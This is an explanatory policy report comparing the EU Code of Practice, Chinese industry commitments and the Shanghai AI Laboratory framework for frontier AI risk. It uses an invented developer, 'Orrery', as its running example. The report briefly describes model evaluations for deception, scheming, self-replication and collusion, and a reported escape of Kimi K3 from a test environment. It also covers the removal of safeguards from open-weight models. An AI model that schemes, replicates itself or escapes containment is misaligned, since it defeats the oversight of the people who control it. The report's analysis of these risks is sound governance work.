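Under Measure 1.3, a signatory must keep its Framework up to date and at least state-of-the-art. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining what changed and why. The signatory must also assess the Framework every 12 months after it places a model on the market, or earlier if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the Framework's adequacy or its own adherence to the Framework has been or will be materially undermined. A serious incident involving a competitor's similar model could trigger an earlier assessment.

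The assessment covers adequacy and adherence. For adequacy, the signatory considers whether the rules in its Framework suit its current models and those it expects to develop or use over the next 12 months. For adherence, it lists any times it failed to follow the Framework since the last assessment, explains why, and plans how to correct problems that could recur. If Orrery had let its biologists stop after sixty hours instead of the promised hundred, it would have to record the failure.

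Measure 1.4 requires signatories to give the AI Office unredacted access to the Framework, and to every update, within five business days of confirming it. A Framework is "confirmed" once it has received the approvals that the company's governance procedures require. A signatory must confirm its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. The AI Office should therefore normally have the first version at least about a week before release.

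The AI Office does not have to approve the Framework, and the Code sets no fixed period for objections. Measure 1.4 covers only the Framework and its updates, not the yearly assessment, where a company would admit to breaking its rules. But Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of their processes and key decisions and to provide that information to the AI Office on request, so the Office could ask for the record of Orrery's sixty hours.

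### Tiers, margins and the decision to proceed

Measure 4.1 sets conditions for the tiers but does not set their levels. A signatory must define them by what a model can do, and may add other measures, such as a model's tendency to behave in a certain way. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. Tiers are compulsory for the four specified risks, but the signatory may use different criteria for any other systemic risk if tiers are unsuitable.

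These conditions rule out some of the emptiest frameworks. Orrery could not say only that it would act on "dangerous biological capabilities", because nobody could measure that. Its highest tier also could not be one that its model had already passed. It could still set the tier at ten times the normal success rate instead of twice, but it would have to explain to the AI Office how that choice kept the risk acceptable, and the Office could challenge the reasoning.

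The signatory must also include a safety margin in case a model is more dangerous than its test results suggest. Testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do, its capabilities may improve after the assessment, and users may get around its safeguards. If Orrery's tier begins at twice the normal success rate, Orrery might treat a result of 1.6 times that rate as reaching the tier. Anthropic's 2023 plan to make its tests trigger early served a similar purpose. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but gives no figure, so two companies with the same tier could act at different test scores.

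The Code is more precise about security. Signatories must aim to protect their models from insiders and from outside groups roughly as capable as ten experienced cybersecurity professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. Companies may aim higher, but this is a common minimum for all signatories, which the rules on tiers lack. The security commitment exempts any model less capable than one that anyone can already download.

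After applying its criteria and margin, the signatory will proceed under Measure 4.2 with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. If it has not, or if it can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, it must take appropriate measures before going on. These include withholding or recalling the model where necessary, adding safeguards, and repeating the risk assessment. The measure covers models that a company uses only for its own research as well as those it sells.

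This promise, like the promise to halt in the Seoul commitments, is only as strong as the criteria the company writes for itself. Under the Code, however, the signatory must explain to a regulator why it chose the limit, and then why it concluded that a particular model stayed within it.

### The Model Report

Those reasons go into the Safety and Security Model Report, which Commitment 7 requires for each model, though one report can cover several closely related models. The signatory must give a detailed justification for judging the risks acceptable, including its safety margins, and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also explain how it decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced that decision.

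To support the decision, signatories must provide all test results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, explain how they ran and scored the tests, and compare the risks with and without safeguards. They must also include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. With Orrery's biology trial, the AI Office could use these examples to judge for itself whether the model had given serious help, which it could not do from a table of success rates.

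Signatories must attach any available reports from independent evaluators, subject to confidentiality. If they used no independent evaluators, they must explain which of the Code's exceptions allowed this. They must also describe how they intend to develop the model over the next six months. A small company may give less detail if its size makes that necessary.

A signatory must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, redacting only what national security laws require. The AI Office may accept a delay of up to 15 business days if it believes the signatory is acting in good faith, but the signatory must supply an interim report that justifies proceeding. In that case, the regulator could receive the test results three weeks after customers receive the model. A signatory must update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless the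 model hasn't changed, a stronger one is due in less than a month, or the model qualifies as no riskier than an accepted reference model.

If a serious incident occurs after release, signatories must also send the AI Office an initial report. The deadline is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It normally runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

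### What the public gets

The public has a much weaker claim to this information than the AI Office does. Measure 10.2 commits signatories to publishing summaries of their Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". A signatory can therefore conclude that it need not publish anything, and one that does publish need only include what is necessary for that purpose.

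Even where publication is necessary, the signatory may remove material that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A published summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the assessment results and safeguards, but the measure sets no similar minimum for the Framework. Orrery could therefore disclose that it has tiers for biological risk without disclosing the success rate at which each begins.

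Much depends on what counts as necessary. Orrery could argue that the AI Office already has the full documents, so a public version isn't needed to assess or reduce the risk. A critic could answer that independent biologists can find a flaw in Orrery's trial only if they can read about it. The Code's recitals support the critic to some extent, because they call for every measure to be interpreted in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. But "necessary" is stricter than "useful", and Measure 10.2 does not specify who decides. In practice the signatory will decide first, and the AI Office would have to object. The Future of Life Institute paraphrases the condition as publication "when needed to reduce risks". This omits risk assessment, the purpose that gives outside researchers their best argument for publication.

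There is also an exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models, which a signatory can show to be no riskier than a safe reference model. The reference can be a model that has completed the full risk process and whose Model Report the AI Office has received. It can also be a model that was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, if the signatory knows enough about it and has no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A signatory need not publish a summary of the Model Report for an exempt model, or publish its Framework if all its models are exempt. A cautious developer might therefore never have to publish its Framework, though one that keeps releasing more capable models would struggle to qualify.

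Independent evaluators may also inform the public. Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. This duty does not apply to similarly safe or safer models, and each signatory chooses its evaluators under criteria that it must publish. A signatory normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Evaluators could therefore reveal a dangerous capability even if the signatory kept its own report private. Without the Framework, though, readers might not know whether that capability had crossed one of the signatory's tiers.

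### The taskforce on forecasts and rivals

The AI Office chairs the signatory taskforce, which is meant to help companies apply the Code consistently. The taskforce would be a natural place to agree on common tiers or a shared forecasting method. The available accounts of its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, mention neither, but the meeting covered two matters that affect how signatories use tiers and forecasts.

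According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the AI Office presented ways in which analysing real-world use could add to the tests that companies run before release. This analysis could also improve their forecasts of when they will pass the next tier, because the Code commits signatories to using their best efforts to collect relevant information after release. If Orrery's customers were already getting more biological help from a model than its testers had, Orrery would have reason to expect the next tier sooner.

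The other was the marginal-risk clause. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* explains that these clauses cover cases where a provider considers changing its safety approach because rivals are deploying increasingly capable but potentially unsafe models. If a competitor sold a model that had passed Orrery's biological tier and had poor filters, a marginal-risk clause could let Orrery release a similar model on the ground that it adds little to the existing danger. The tier would stay in the Framework, but what Orrery did when its own model reached that tier would depend on the competitor's conduct.

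The AI Office told signatories to use such clauses, which make a rival's model the baseline for acceptable risk, only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, a German trade report, goes further and claims that a provider must document which rival model it is comparing against, and that the AI Office may reject its evidence. CADE's summaries contain neither requirement, so these may be the magazine's own interpretation. The magazine also reports that the Office has not settled how to decide whether a rival's model is less safe. Under the Code's recitals, the chapter should be interpreted in line with AI Office guidance on the AI Act, but it is uncertain whether remarks at a taskforce meeting count as guidance.

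## China's industry commitments and model risk framework

China has two sets of industry commitments on AI safety, and neither requires a company to write a safety framework, publish one or give one to a regulator. The Chinese document that most resembles Anthropic's or OpenAI's framework comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. No company has to follow it. Companies that offer chatbots to the public do face binding state rules, but the tests under those rules mostly cover what the chatbot says.

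### Seventeen companies and six promises

The China AI Industry Alliance (AIIA) announced its Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments on 24 December 2024. The first 17 companies to sign included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI (China AI Industry Alliance, 2024). Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, was not among them. The commitments have no threshold for computing power or revenue, and the signatories include companies better known for other work, such as the network operator China Mobile and the security firm 360.

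The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data, secure their infrastructure, be more open about their models and do safety research. This research was to include assessing "uncontrollable elements" in new applications such as robots and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own).

CAICT, the ministry think tank that runs AIIA's secretariat, then asked signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out these promises. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, it asked how they organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for safety evaluations, so that it could compile good practice for the industry. CAICT cited OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and encouraged companies to share their own risk evaluation methods. It evidently knew the American frameworks and wanted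 something closer to them than the commitments require. Concordia AI takes the request as a sign that CAICT was serious, but a company could keep all six promises without reporting in nearly that much detail.

### The seven commitments of July 2025

CnAISDA, which launched the next version, is a network that presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Its founding members include Tsinghua and Peking universities, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, led the launch at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. The Chinese cybersecurity site Secrss republished CAICT's announcement with the full text in Chinese and English. The document is called a "commitments framework", but it contains only the promises themselves. Companies that adopt it undertake to:

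1. appoint a person responsible for AI safety and a specialist team, define "realistic security and safety risk baselines", take appropriate measures when they release models openly, and manage risks throughout development and deployment;
2. have red-teaming experts, who look for weaknesses by attacking a model, "rigorously test AI models prior to their release or update";
3. protect training data from tampering, and encrypt and control access to business secrets and users' private data;
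4. monitor the hardware and software that run their AI systems, test them regularly for ways in, and prepare for emergencies;
5. "proactively disclose safety and security governance measures", and tell the public what a model can do, where it falls short and what risks it may carry;
6. research frontier safety, publish the findings, assess how people might abuse AI in frontier fields and prevent such abuse in high-risk situations;
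7. take part in international discussions of AI safety, share their experience of assessing and reducing risks, and help the public learn to use AI.

The first five commitments are almost identical to those of 2024. The seventh is new, and its emphasis on international cooperation fits the Carnegie Endowment's view that the government probably backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions.

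The change to the sixth commitment is harder to interpret. CAICT described the prevention of frontier risks as an addition. The sentence on abuse is new, but it replaced the 2024 sentence about bias, discrimination and uncontrollable elements in agents and robots. The new text covers deliberate misuse more clearly but no longer mentions loss of control. It names no specific type of misuse, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, so each company has to decide which situations count as "high-risk scenarios".

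AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek signed in 2024 but was absent from this second round. It describes the new version as only a slight expansion of the old one.

### What a company can do under these promises

Neither text defines "risk baseline", though the term suggests a threshold. In the Chinese wording, baselines should fit "actual needs", which suggests that each company may consider its own business when it sets them. Orrery could set a baseline requiring its models to refuse 95% of harmful requests in a standard test, but this would not commit it to any action if a model doubled volunteers' success at planning the production of a pathogen. Neither text includes anything like the Seoul promise to withhold a model whose risks a company cannot reduce enough.

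The promise to test before release is firmer, because a company that released an untested model would clearly have broken it. Its weakness is the choice of tests. For large models, the text prioritizes general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. It doesn't include tests like the pathogen trial, so Orrery could keep this promise by checking only whether its model gives reliable medical and legal advice.

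Open release matters more for Chinese developers than for Anthropic or OpenAI, because many Chinese developers let anyone download their models' weights. The commitments call only for "appropriate" measures. They don't specify whether a company should test what happens when someone removes the safeguards, or delay publication if the result is bad. They also don't mention protecting unpublished weights from theft, although the promises on data and infrastructure would presumably help.

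The disclosure promise comes closest to a published framework. Orrery could satisfy it with a web page about its safety team and a short account of each model's uses and limits. CAICT would probably welcome a full framework with thresholds and decision rules, but both options count as disclosure under the text.

### How the Shanghai framework judges a risk

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published version 1.0 of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025, the same month as the CnAISDA commitments, and version 2.0 in July 2026. The laboratory belongs to CnAISDA, but the framework and the commitments have different authors, and signing the commitments does not oblige a company to use the framework. In November 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adapted the framework for models with published weights. Concordia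 AI wrote it with Z.AI, the developer formerly called Zhipu.

The framework takes a developer through six stages: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing the risks, evaluating them, reducing them, and assigning responsibility for the whole process. Its analysis considers three things together:

- The deployment environment is the setting in which people use the model, including the users, the applicable rules and the available oversight.
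- The threat source is whoever or whatever could set off the harm, such as a malicious user, a careless operator or the model itself.
- The enabling capability is the ability that makes the harm possible when the model runs without extra safeguards.

Suppose Orrery's model can explain why a laboratory experiment failed. That ability could matter a great deal to someone who already has a pathogen and some training, but much less to someone with neither. It would also matter less if the model ran only on Orrery's servers, where the company can check users' identities and block suspicious requests, than if strangers could run it on their own computers. The framework emphasizes "bottleneck" capabilities, those without which the harm could not happen. If a group could get everything it needed except a way to solve failed experiments, troubleshooting would be the bottleneck and Orrery should test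 for it first.

This approach accounts for a capability being more dangerous in some settings than in others, but it also gives a developer more to argue about. If the threshold is twice the normal success rate, a result of 2.3 times that rate clearly crosses it. If the setting and the likely attackers also count, Orrery could accept that result and still claim that its identity checks make the risk tolerable. The American frameworks allow a similar argument after a model crosses a threshold, when the company decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Tse and colleagues allow it in setting the threshold itself, which they treat as an overall judgment with no separate test for each dimension.

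The framework defines a red line as an unacceptable outcome and a yellow line as an early warning that a developer needs stronger protection. These lines divide models into three zones. A developer can release a green-zone model with ordinary precautions and continued monitoring. A yellow-zone model requires stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is in the red zone, the developer should suspend its development, its deployment or both.

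Version 2.0 specifies red lines for cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control. This common set of red lines is an important difference from the Seoul commitments and companies' own frameworks. If several developers adopted it, outsiders could at least ask whether each developer's models had crossed the same lines. However, Version 2.0 can only recommend that developers adopt them.

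### What the laboratory found when it tested models

As soon as the framework appeared, the laboratory applied it to recent frontier models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the models in seven risk areas and placed all of them in the green or yellow zone. In February 2026 the laboratory published version 1.5 of the report, which covered newer models and fewer risk areas.

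| Risk area | Finding in July 2025 | Change in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | No model crossed the yellow line | More complex attack scenarios |
| Biological and chemical risks | Testers could not rule out the yellow zone for most models | Not among the areas covered |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models in the yellow zone | Tests of newer models' ability to persuade other models |
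| Uncontrolled AI research and development | No model crossed the yellow line | Focus on agents that expand their own memory and tools |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow | Updated assessment |
| Self-replication | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow | Updated assessment |
| Collusion between AI systems | No model crossed a red line | Not among the areas covered |

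Chen and colleagues found the clearest warning signs in persuasion, where they put most models in the yellow zone because the models were effective at influencing people. The framework calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment for models in that zone. The developers of those models had not agreed to follow the framework, so the finding did not oblige them to act.

The biological and chemical result is weaker than "no red lines crossed" suggests, because Chen and colleagues could not show that most models were below the yellow line. They wrote that stronger claims would need detailed threat modelling and a deeper assessment. This area seems to have most needed a second round, but *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), the February edition, covers five other areas instead. It adds tested measures for reducing the risks it examines, which the first edition's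 findings did not include.

The tests were not fully independent of the framework either. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Concordia AI, which co-wrote the framework, ran the biological and chemical evaluation. This is not improper, and the people who drew the lines may know best how to test for them. But another group might draw the yellow line elsewhere or be better at eliciting a model's capabilities. A green result means only that these testers, using these methods, did not find enough to trigger a warning.

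The reassuring cyber result of 2025 is also out of date. Later that year, the laboratory and two partner institutions tested seven frontier models on PACEbench, a more realistic benchmark. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, none of them got past real defences such as web application firewalls, and performance fell sharply when an attack involved several machines. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. According to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, researchers also said that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had escaped a closed test environment at the UK AI Security Institute.

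Concordia AI runs a separate public monitor of frontier risks and released the monitor's second version at the World AI Conference in July 2026. In the headline of its August update in *AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. In May it had reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. The monitor measures risk differently from the laboratory's zones, so its results don't show that any model has crossed one of the framework's red lines.

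### Adapting the framework to open weights

Version 2.0's measures for yellow-zone models include checking who the users are, restricting the model's inputs and outputs, and overseeing where people deploy it. A developer loses all three controls once anyone can download the weights, and it cannot take the weights back. This is a problem in China, where leading developers often publish their weights.

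Tse and colleagues ask developers of open models to act at a lower level of capability. If Orrery's limit for a model on its own servers is twice the normal success rate, its limit for an open model might be 1.5 times. These numbers are invented because the companion gives none. They also ask the developer to test the most dangerous version that others could make from the model. In Orrery's case, the volunteers would use a copy that skilled engineers had trained to stop refusing requests.

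Ordinary users may not be able to remove safeguards from a large model, but a professional team can do it once and publish the result. Research cited in the companion found that training a model on as few as ten unrelated examples could undo leading methods for making it "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data seems to last longer, since a model can't recover what it never learned. Even then, a user could supply the missing information in a prompt or connect the model to a search tool.

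The companion also includes a fourth dimension, a society's resilience. A release crosses the threshold when the deployment environment, threat sources and capabilities together create more risk than society can absorb. A country with good cyber defences and compulsory checks on orders of synthetic DNA might therefore tolerate a model that would be too dangerous elsewhere. This makes sense for a hosted model available in one country, but is less convincing for open weights, which anyone can download in countries with weaker defences. The companion doesn't specify whose resilience should determine the threshold.

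The framework sets out release options for each zone. A developer can release a green-zone model in full if the remaining risk is acceptable even for versions that others modify. For a yellow-zone model, the developer should consider a staged release, access for approved researchers, or hosting the model itself while it evaluates whether to publish the weights. If a model crosses a red line, the developer should not publish it before evaluating it again. A developer that discovers the problem after publication can only rely on help from others, such as the platforms that distribute copies.

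The companion uses Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 as its example of a staged release. Z.AI first had selected security partners test the model, then gave more users access through its own service, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. The account relies on Z.AI's own statement, and Z.AI helped write the companion, so the example shows that a Chinese developer can release a model in stages, but not how strict the evaluations were.

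The companion supports both sides of the dispute over baselines. It recommends comparing an open model with existing tools and proprietary models, and treats the added risk as minimal if the same abilities are already cheap and easy to get. Releases well below the frontier would get a lighter evaluation. But the companion also warns that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one, and says developers should review the trend periodically. Nothing else in this part of the companion would stop successive developers from each using the previous release to justify their own.

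The companion leaves out loss-of-control risks because it finds no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes them worse. Developers would have to use version 2.0 for those risks. Z.AI helped write the companion, but that is different from adopting a safety framework of its own. The companion makes recommendations to developers and contains no promise about what Z.AI will do with its next model.

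### CAICT, the ministry and the filing system

CAICT belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, so the industry commitments are not wholly private. After launching the 2025 version, CAICT said it would implement them through disclosure and testing. In November 2025 it published tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI, all signatories to the AIIA commitments. Concordia AI reports that CAICT rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one controllable. In tests where models generated code from written requests, non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts.

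These tests applied one method to several companies' models, which the commitments alone do not ensure, but they covered the safety of code rather than the full range of frontier risks. The accompanying report, CAICT's main publication on AI safety that year, did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear misuse. It gave loss of control medium-to-low priority on the grounds that the danger was very severe but unlikely in the near term. It also observed that foreign evaluations concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic law, policy and values. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (January 2026), a report on AI safety governance, said that industry urgently needed a comprehensive, systematic framework for action, which the commitments of the previous two years had evidently not provided.

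China's binding check comes from a different part of the government, the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main AI regulator. Under interim measures of July 2023, a company must register a generative AI service such as a chatbot before offering it to the public. Concordia AI's *2024 in Review* (2025) counts 302 registered systems by the end of 2024 and compares the process to a licensing regime. The developer tests its model against a bank of questions and gives regulators access before release so they can check its performance. Provincial and national authorities must both approve the model.

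This gives the state much more control before release than California or the EU has over frontier models. SB 53 doesn't require a model to be approved, and the EU's AI Office can receive a Model Report on the day the model goes on sale. But the Chinese questions mainly concern content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination and commercial violations. The technical document behind them also mentions long-term risks such as deception, self-replication and misuse for cyberattacks, but the assessment doesn't focus on them. If Orrery applied to register its chatbot, it could expect close attention to the chatbot's political answers and much less to whether the chatbot could help someone work with pathogens.

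### The governance frameworks and the standards to come

The state has also published general guidance on AI risks, called the AI Safety Governance Framework. The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), a standards body that works under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance, issued the first version in September 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls that version a "toolbox" rather than a new hard law. The framework describes risks and countermeasures across the whole field of AI, and developers do not have to turn it into a framework for their own models.

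Version 2.0, dated 15 September 2025, kept this structure and added principles for grading risks by seriousness, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. It also added a principle on trustworthy applications and preventing loss of control. In China Daily (2025), Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory called this a "major leap" from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. The official guidance thus gave control more prominence two months after the industry commitments dropped their mention of uncontrollable elements.

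TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* on 14 September 2026. Research institutes and companies helped draft it, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework warns that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating pace and that people may fail to predict or control how it develops, but it still describes promoting innovation as the first priority. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, reports that version 3.0 has five levels of risk and a separate scheme for agents. Under this scheme, an organisation would give each agent its own identity and as few permissions as possible, require human approval for high-risk actions, and withdraw the agent's credentials when it is retired.

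The same commentary shows that the official idea of AI risk is much broader than that of a safety framework. The risks in Version 3.0 include the loss of cultural diversity, supply disruptions caused by other countries' export controls, and information that threatens the state's ideological security. A developer that followed all of Version 3.0 would cover many subjects that Anthropic and OpenAI leave out of their frameworks, but might still have no rule about when to stop training a model.

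More specific duties could come from technical standards. In January 2025 TC260 circulated a draft plan of 24 existing and future standards, including new ones on loss of control, risk assessment and agents. A committee at the industry ministry published its own plans that March, with a target of two to three years. Progress has since been uneven. The emergency-response guidelines TC260 issued in September 2025 do not explicitly address frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

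The 2026 World AI Conference also addressed frontier AI safety, mostly in general terms. The chair's statement called on countries to strengthen safeguards for frontier models, according to MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026). Tsinghua AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) reports that CnAISDA held a closed-door meeting there on evaluating and setting standards for frontier AI.

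Work on agents has gone further. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry and the state's economic planning body issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk. The Standard reports that the policy requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and that China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, Concordia AI's chief executive, says it would be the world's first such standard. If the final text sets specific tests or limits, they will bind Chinese developers regardless of what each company writes in its own framework.

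## Three views of the resemblance: convergence, common paperwork, or different duties in one form

A developer could honour the Chinese commitments, comply with SB 53 and keep its promises under the EU Code using documents with much the same headings. Some researchers think the documents are similar because governments and developers are settling on a common way to control severe risks, while others think they are only settling on a common way to write about them. The documents may also serve different purposes in the three places, in which case their similar form would be poor evidence either that the rules have converged or that they are empty.

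### The case for convergence

Singer, who co-directs the Carnegie Endowment's research on Chinese AI, argued in January 2025 that the resemblance showed convergence. The American and Chinese governments had agreed on very little about frontier AI beyond keeping decisions about nuclear weapons in human hands. But when he compared AIIA's December 2024 commitments with the Seoul commitments, he found that companies in both countries had promised many of the same things, sometimes in identical wording. They would attack their own models to find severe threats, be open about what the models could and couldn't do, and set up internal structures for safety. Sixteen Chinese companies that had not signed at Seoul signed AIIA's text, and most of the companies that built powerful generative models had now signed one or the other.

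Promises like these are easy to make, so the argument depends on whether they lead to anything. Singer thought they might, because the industry ministry guides AIIA and regulation had followed the alliance's earlier pledges. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA's working groups, led by CAICT officials, wrote recommendations and a joint pledge on self-discipline, which he says became the foundation of China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. He also noted that China often launches its own version of an idea, in the Communist Party's vocabulary, before joining an international effort. In 2023, for example, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration, the joint statement from Britain's AI safety summit. AIIA's commitments could therefore have been a step towards the Seoul commitments rather than a substitute for them.

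Later events partly supported this reading. MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul commitments the following month, but Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek did not. The precedent for regulation is harder to judge. Chinese officials had their own reasons to control deepfakes and recommendation algorithms, which affect what people see and believe, and they may feel less urgency about a model that could help someone make a pathogen. Nearly two years after the AIIA commitments, China still had no rule requiring developers to write a safety framework.

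Singer himself pointed out the largest gap in the comparison: the Seoul commitments centre on red lines and what a company will do if a model crosses one, while the Chinese text has no red lines. He suggested that the Chinese government was relying on AI for economic growth and didn't want to look restrictive so soon after its crackdown on technology companies. The Chinese text goes further than Seoul on securing data and critical infrastructure, and it has a specific line on open-source models. But without red lines, a framework is only a list of good practices. Orrery, the invented developer, could run its pathogen trial and release the model whatever the result.

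Singer was more cautious by October 2025, when he wrote in AI Frontiers with Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest. He still thought the Chinese commitments closely mirrored Seoul's, but noted that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. The three were more encouraged by Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests, which covered similar risks to American and British tests and even used the UK AI Security Institute's software. This seems better evidence of convergence than similar wording, because the laboratory had to choose similar tests and run them, though the results don't bind any company.

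In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) compare China with the EU and the American states and see an "emerging global convergence" around safety frameworks. In their view, official documents in all three places recognise similar dangers, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. They also find similar thresholds of severity. The most severe tier in China's plan for natural disasters is consistent with dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, which is roughly SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk.

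Zhang and colleagues then show how a framework could fit into China's existing emergency system. The Emergency Response Law covers preparing for emergencies, monitoring for signs of them, responding and rebuilding. Thresholds with safeguards planned in advance would be part of the preparation, and repeated tests for dangerous capabilities would be part of the monitoring, much as the earthquake authorities track seismic activity. They propose that the state approve a generative AI service only if its developer has a safety framework and the model has passed tests for catastrophic risks.

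This is a practical suggestion, and it answers the objection that frameworks are too American to work in China. But it also means that much of the Chinese side of the convergence is a recommendation, not an observation. The paper acknowledges that China's current rules mainly target content and security. It also cites a study by Siddiqui and colleagues of more than 40 American and Chinese policy documents. That study found that American laboratories define and test for dangerous capabilities in their frameworks, while Chinese laboratories acknowledge the practice but have not systematically adopted it.

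Some commentators go further than this evidence allows. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, a commentary from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), counts China among the countries with a published frontier risk framework and concludes that the major powers are beginning to agree on AI's most catastrophic risks. Even if they are, they could still place different limits on developers.

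### The Code as the start of a global standard

The case for convergence between California and the EU doesn't depend on Chinese intentions. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU Code's Safety and Security chapter called it the best framework of its kind in the world and said it could be "a starting point for global standards". Their statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, also lists what the Commission would have to do. They wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, with 200 people working on the AI Act overall, and a separate team to watch the frontier of AI development. They suggested reviewing the chapter about every two years, and wanted the Office to work much more closely with other countries, using what it learned from companies' reports. So their confidence depended partly on the EU having enough skilled people to read the documents it asked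 for.

*The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025) explains how the Code might change companies' behaviour. Siméon Campos founded SaferAI, which rates companies' frameworks and helped write the one used by G42 of Abu Dhabi. He complained that each company had been picking the practices that suited it. One tested for persuasion and another didn't, and no company was better than the others in every respect. The Code's list of four compulsory risks would end some of this selectiveness.

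He also expected companies to write down the scenarios they feared. If Orrery says only that it guards against "biological misuse", nobody can tell whether doubling the volunteers' success rate is a sensible threshold. If it describes a small group with a rented laboratory and repeated failed experiments, a biologist can argue that such a group would need much less help. Campos thought most companies had not been doing this publicly, which made their thresholds hard to criticise.

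The Code's "state of the art" requirement could also lead companies to adopt outside research. Before the Code, someone who invented a better test had to persuade each laboratory to use it, and laboratories would probably refuse a costly one. Campos thought there was now a substantial chance that the AI Office would ask companies to use a good new method within eight to twelve months. He also hoped to see risks estimated as ranges, such as a 1% to 10% chance that someone would misuse a model to kill more than a thousand people. That hope may be too optimistic, since the Code also accepts words such as "moderate".

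Campos, an advocate of regulation, predicted that the Code would raise safety standards at both the weakest and the strongest companies. He was more excited about its effect on the strongest. He thought the weakest would probably do as little as they could get away with, and he doubted that the EU alone could force them to manage risks well. But once a leading company had developed better methods, others could copy them. Company representatives had also told him that they gave the Code much higher priority than the Seoul commitments. His rough guess was that companies would have to fulfil about three-quarters of the Code's commitments by mid-2026.

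A common format may help even where the law sets no common limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) draws on earlier work by Alaga and colleagues to give several reasons for assessing published frameworks. Regulators can look for breaches and for gaps in the law. Investors can judge a company's exposure to AI risks, and businesses that build on a model can see which risks they might inherit. If every framework is weak in the same place, the underlying science may be immature and need more research. By December 2025, METR was comparing the policies of twelve companies.

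Comparing frameworks puts pressure on a company whose framework lacks something that all its rivals have, such as a plan for securing model weights. It works less well for thresholds, because a reader who sees that Orrery promises to act when volunteers do twice as well, and that a rival promises to act on "significant" help, cannot tell which company would stop first. Comparison also requires access to the documents. Campos noted that governments would get the fullest information, and he encouraged other jurisdictions, including the United States, to be more ambitious and specific about what companies tell the public. The next month, California enacted SB 53, which gave the public a right to the document but not to any particular level of detail.

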